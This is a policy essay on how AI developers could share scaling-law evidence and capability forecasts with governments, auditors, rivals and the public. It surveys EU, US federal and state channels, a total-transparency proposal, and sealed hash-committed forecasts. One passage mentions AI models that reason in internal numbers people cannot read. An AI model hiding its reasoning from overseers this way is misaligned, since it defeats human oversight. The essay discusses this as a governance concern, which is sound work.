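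Results shared with a government can leak through hackers, legislators or staff who take jobs in industry. A rival developer can benefit without any leak, because its researchers can use a training method the day they read about it. Officials usually have a legal duty of confidentiality, while a rival is bound by a contract at most, and a court can't undo what the rival's researchers have learned.

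### What a government would need

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share details of current and upcoming training runs only with governments, including the model's architecture, compute, training techniques and data filtering. Safety test results, incidents and evidence of dangerous abilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers, provided those developers report the same things about their own models. A government body that receives such information should be able to keep it secure, understand it and act on it, and be independent enough to act impartially.

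Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, and a scaling result can belong to more than one. A forecast that the next model will be able to break into company networks is evidence of a dangerous ability, but the fitted law behind the forecast is a detail of development. A developer could share the forecast with rivals and the law only with the government.

A government also needs the same figures for several models before it can see a trend. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a confidential national database of advanced models, partly so that officials can make forecasts with scaling laws. Developers would report each model's size, compute, training data and test scores before releasing it, and would check their entries twice a year. The proposed fields don't include pretraining loss, so officials could relate scores to compute but couldn't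 fit a loss curve. Developers could also maintain entries for only the most capable models in a family, which saves paperwork but leaves out smaller models that a scaling law depends on. The registry could easily add a field for pretraining loss and require developers to maintain entries for the smaller models.

### Binding channels in Europe and the American states

The European Union has the broadest channel in force. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10^25 operations. It must also keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can demand. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the model's architecture, number of parameters and compute, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the methods for cleaning and filtering data.

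The list covers much of the recipe for a single model, but it omits pretraining loss, results from smaller models and any fitted law. A developer could therefore comply fully without telling the AI Office anything about the scaling trend. The Office can request further information when it checks compliance, so it could probably obtain a loss curve by asking for one.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need and delete it when they no longer need it. These rules reduce the damage from a leak, but they also make it harder to collect scaling evidence, which becomes more useful as the series of results gets longer. The AI Office would have to justify keeping figures for models that nobody uses any more. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or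 €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025. Those who sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models before putting it on the market. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far, and explain their assumptions. Of the disclosures made through channels now in force, this estimate is the closest to a scaling forecast. A company may well base it on a private scaling law, but doesn't have to disclose that scaling law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

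California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services only a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must also publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

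SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose a loss curve or an exact compute figure. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later training, so officials know only that a covered model is above that threshold. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below it, so the duties for frontier models may not apply to them, though Anthropic can report on them anyway.

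New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and after amendments it largely follows California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act focuses on safety frameworks and incidents and doesn't require scaling evidence either.

### Voluntary channels in the United States

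The federal government mostly gets access to models. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and has since renegotiated them. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. It can test their models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

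Testing every major model would let CAISI track how capability changes over time without relying on scores from the companies. CAISI still wouldn't know how much compute each model took or what the next one should be able to do.

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second channel, mainly for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can ask the government to decide whether a model still in development belongs in this category. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. The order doesn't mention scaling data, and it rules out any licensing requirement.

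Thirty days is a short warning if companies have new capabilities for three to nine months before announcing them, as Kokotajlo guesses. The government also keeps much of the process secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the government finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether it went further than the order. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes, and proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres would also be suited to handling scaling evidence, because they already have secure facilities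 and don't depend on AI developers for money.

Several companies' secrets held by one government are also a more attractive target than a single company's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract attackers. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That case may lead companies that expect a similar order to tell the government as little as a voluntary scheme allows.

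Voluntary promises have a mixed record. Companies had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results, and OpenAI issued no such report for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. OpenAI's plan to brief third parties on GPT-4 was an even looser commitment because it had no date.

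Under a White House accord on AI, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the pledges mentions scaling results, though an auditor could ask for some.

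*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would go further. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities or development inputs may grow. CAISI could hardly enforce such a limit without measurements from successive models, so this proposal is the most likely to bring scaling evidence to the government. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

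### The cryptography disclosure as a model

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in widely used encryption before telling the public. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported this to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged a faster move to newer encryption standards that don't share the weaknesses. On December 5, the companies publicly confirmed that the weaknesses existed but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

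Anthropic had been much more open in July about results that affected no system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. So the company publishes full details of an attack if nobody depends on the broken system, and otherwise gives little more than a warning.

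Much of this applies to scaling. People who run computer systems can start replacing their encryption without knowing how the attack works, and a regulator can prepare for a much stronger model without knowing how the developer trained it. Independent discovery makes both warnings more urgent, because if two companies have separately found the weaknesses or an efficient training method, a third may do so soon. Competitors or attackers also learn from the bare announcement that there is something to find, as they did from McCandlish's remark about compute.

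*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how conflicting statements about the news unsettled markets for a week before the companies and officials coordinated their messages. A vague report that a company has seen a sudden jump in its scaling curve could have a similar effect. The company and the government should agree in advance on what they will tell the public, including at least one number.

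The comparison fails when it comes to the remedy. Replacement standards exist, and once people switch to them, the secret attack loses most of its value, though it would still work on old messages that somebody had recorded. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the need for secrecy should shrink as others do the same. No similar switch makes a training recipe harmless. The recipe stays useful to whoever has it until a better one replaces it, and by then several developers may have used it to build stronger models.

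Neither of the companies that reported the encryption weaknesses had created them, so they lost little by disclosing them in full. But a developer that reports a jump in its own models' performance may be ordered to stop training or delay a product, which gives it a reason to play down the result or report it late. Officials would also find its claim harder to check, because they would need access to the company's training runs, whereas an expert can test many encryption attacks on a computer with a key made for the purpose.

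A government that receives scaling evidence needs a plan for using it and some power to verify it. The government also has more reason to leave out the recipe, because it can't count on the recipe losing its value within a year.

### Letting rivals see everything

The boldest proposal for sharing among developers comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Plan A* (2026) recommends that the United States and China regulate advanced AI jointly, so that neither has to cut corners for fear of the other. The plan centres on what the group calls total research transparency. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone could see anything one AI researcher can see, including training code, scaling curves and designs. Anyone could also run the experiments a company's own researchers can run. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

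The plan would cap the data leaving research data centres at about a megabyte a second and make a public copy of all of it. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take nearly 12 days to transfer out, while a megabyte of training code would take one second. As the group intends, the limit gives some protection to weights but almost none to training recipes.

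Cotra likes the idea, partly because of her experience at METR. When METR assessed several companies in early 2026, it had to show that each question was obviously connected to the risk of misaligned AI. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it couldn't easily discover problems nobody had thought of. With full transparency, outsiders could examine the details before deciding what mattered. Competitors' researchers, who know most about the work and have the strongest reason to complain, could point out a breach of the rules as it happened.

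But Cotra calls the proposal "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would surrender much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. METR does this kind of work, so she has an interest in it, but she acknowledges that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

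### How mutual disclosure changes the acceleration argument

When one company publishes a recipe, its rivals speed up and it gets nothing in return. When all of them share, everyone speeds up at once. Suppose three developers each know a different data improvement worth a factor of 1.5. After sharing, each has all three, so each gains a further

1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

That equals at most about six months of compute growth at the recent rate, since the improvements would partly overlap. Without any other rule, mutual disclosure would speed up the whole field and narrow the gap between competitors, which is dangerous according to several race models.

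*Plan A* avoids this by also limiting the pace. If regulators decide how capable the next models may be, a better recipe lets a developer reach the limit more cheaply but not go past it. Sharing also weakens the motive for finding new methods, because a company that discovers one gains no lead. The AI Futures Project's example is models that reason in internal numbers people can't read. Many researchers would regret losing readable reasoning, but each company has a reason to study the unreadable kind in case a competitor gets there first. No company would need to study it if they could all see that nobody was seriously trying to develop it.

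An enforced limit would mostly remove the months of acceleration estimated for one-sided publication, but they would return if the limit failed. A country that left the agreement would start with everyone's best methods, as would a secret project that had never joined. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it considers bad regulation a bigger danger than covert projects. It also wants most progress to come from larger training runs, so that there are fewer new methods to leak.

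The group's rough estimates suggest that partial security measures would still let many secrets out. It guesses that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak under total transparency, and 47% if researchers and auditors worked inside a secure site but could go home, and only approved reports came out. The figure falls to 14% only if the researchers can't leave or communicate with the outside. The group says that it lacks security expertise and would welcome better forecasts. If the numbers are even roughly right, a confidentiality agreement among competing companies would only weakly protect a recipe, because people can memorise much of it.

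The group acknowledges that full openness may also discourage a company from studying its models' bad behaviour, since it couldn't keep the results private. Confidential disclosure to a few auditors or other companies would leave it freer to look for problems.

### Narrower exchanges between rivals

Companies can't set up anything like *Plan A* by themselves. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and if competitors exchange sensitive plans, that can be evidence of such an agreement. European law has similar rules. An agreement to slow down would probably attract more suspicion than an exchange of data, because it directly limits what customers can buy. A 1993 American law treats joint research more leniently and reduces the damages for ventures that notify the authorities, but it doesn't give competitors general permission to coordinate their releases.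 A treaty or statute could remove most of this problem by making disclosure compulsory.

Rival developers can already exchange narrow kinds of information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Each member could also share its forecast of when its models will reach a dangerous level of skill, without sharing the scaling curve behind it.

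A neutral body could also collect each developer's loss on a common test text and return only the average. This works badly with few participants. If only two companies take part and the average is 0.73, a company with a loss of 0.76 can work out that the other's is 0.70. With five companies, each can work out only the average of the other four. There are barely enough leading developers for this, so the body would also have to delay its figures by some months.

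Security gets worse with every participant. If each of six companies has a 5% chance of leaking a shared secret in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%

Companies that share results in confidence have different levels of security, and attackers will target the weakest, so the careful companies take on a risk they can't control. That risk is tolerable for test scores, because a developer loses little if they leak, but it is a strong objection to sharing a data method outside a binding agreement.

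### Sealed forecasts

A developer can let anyone check its predictions without revealing its training recipe or, at first, the predictions themselves. Before training starts, it writes down a forecast and either deposits it with someone else or publishes its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, but there is no practical way to recover the file from the hash or to write a different file that produces the same hash.

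Suppose on March 1 a developer writes a document predicting that its next model will have a loss of 0.70 on a certain test file, with a 90% interval from 0.69 to 0.71. The document also predicts that the model will solve 15% of a set of hacking tasks, with an interval from 5% to 30%. The developer adds a long random number to the document, then publishes hashes of the document and the test file. On September 1, after training has finished, it releases the document and reports a loss of 0.67 and a score of 45%. Anyone can hash the document and compare the result with the hash from March.

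The random number stops people from guessing the contents. There are only 201 possible losses between 0.600 and 0.800 in steps of a thousandth, and 101 whole percentages, which makes 20,301 combinations. Without the random number, a rival that knew the wording could hash every combination almost instantly and see which one matched.

If the hashes match, the developer wrote the forecast by March 1 and hasn't changed it since. The public learns that both results fell outside the developer's intervals. A published hash would have made OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast more convincing, because readers had to take the company's word for when it made the prediction.

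A matching hash doesn't show that the model scored 45%, so an assessor or regulator still has to check the result. It also doesn't show that the forecast was honest. A company can always be right by predicting a range as wide as 0.5 to 0.9 for the loss, so outsiders should look at the width of the intervals as well as the number of misses. A series of forecasts is more informative than one. If a company's 90% intervals were accurate and its errors independent, it would miss three or more times out of five less than 1% of the time. Errors from the same faulty scaling law would tend to occur together, but three misses would still be good grounds for distrust.

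The method fails if the developer can choose which forecasts to open. It could seal twenty forecasts, for losses of 0.61, 0.62 and so on up to 0.80, publish the hashes in different places and later open only the closest one. It could also seal a single honest forecast for each of eight training runs, get half of them right and open only those four. Every opened forecast would match its hash, and the developer would seem to have a perfect record.

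To prevent this, each large run should have one numbered entry in a public log, with a date fixed in advance for opening its forecast. A forecast that is still unopened after that date should count as a failure, even if the company abandons the run. The log won't show runs that the company never entered, so someone needs an independent count of large runs. Cloud providers' records or the compute notifications required in Europe could help establish that count.

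A hash gives no warning until the company reveals the forecast behind it. A regulator that receives the full document in March can act on it immediately and count how many forecasts exist. The best arrangement is to give the regulator the document and publish only the hash. The document should leave out exact compute, since rivals will read it once it is public.

Anthropic and OpenAI haven't named the algorithms affected by the weaknesses announced on December 5, which raises doubt about relying on hashes. Both companies said that the newer US encryption standards are safe, though, and one of those standards is built from common hash functions. A cautious developer could publish hashes from two unrelated functions, so that a flaw in one wouldn't let anyone change the forecast.

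The table recommends what each recipient should get. The last column describes what holds the company or the recipient to the arrangement.

| Recipient | Layer to disclose | Main benefit | Leak risk | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Loss trend, compute for each base model and full forecasts; recipe only for a specific investigation | Can revise thresholds and demand changes | Theft and departing staff | Legal duty of confidentiality for officials, fines for companies |
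| CAISI and the NSA | Loss trend, approximate compute and full forecasts, together with access to models | Can run their own tests and protect government systems | Theft from a store of several companies' secrets | Voluntary agreements |
| California and New York | Risk summaries and expected dates for dangerous abilities | Emergency planning | Low, since summaries contain little technical detail | Civil penalties, from 2027 in New York |
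| Legislative committees | An assessor's full report, read in private | Better-informed laws | Members and staff under political pressure | Committee rules and, in Congress, subpoenas |
| Independent assessors | Fitted law and the training runs behind it | Can check whether the company's claims are true | Theft, or hints in the published report | Contract and continued access |
| Rival developers | Scores on dangerous tasks and forecasts of when models will reach them | Earlier precautions across the industry | Certain use of anything that helps training | Reciprocity; a treaty or statute for anything more |
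| The public | Loss trend and hashes of sealed forecasts | Can judge how well a company predicts its own models | None before opening and little afterwards | A numbered log with fixed opening dates |
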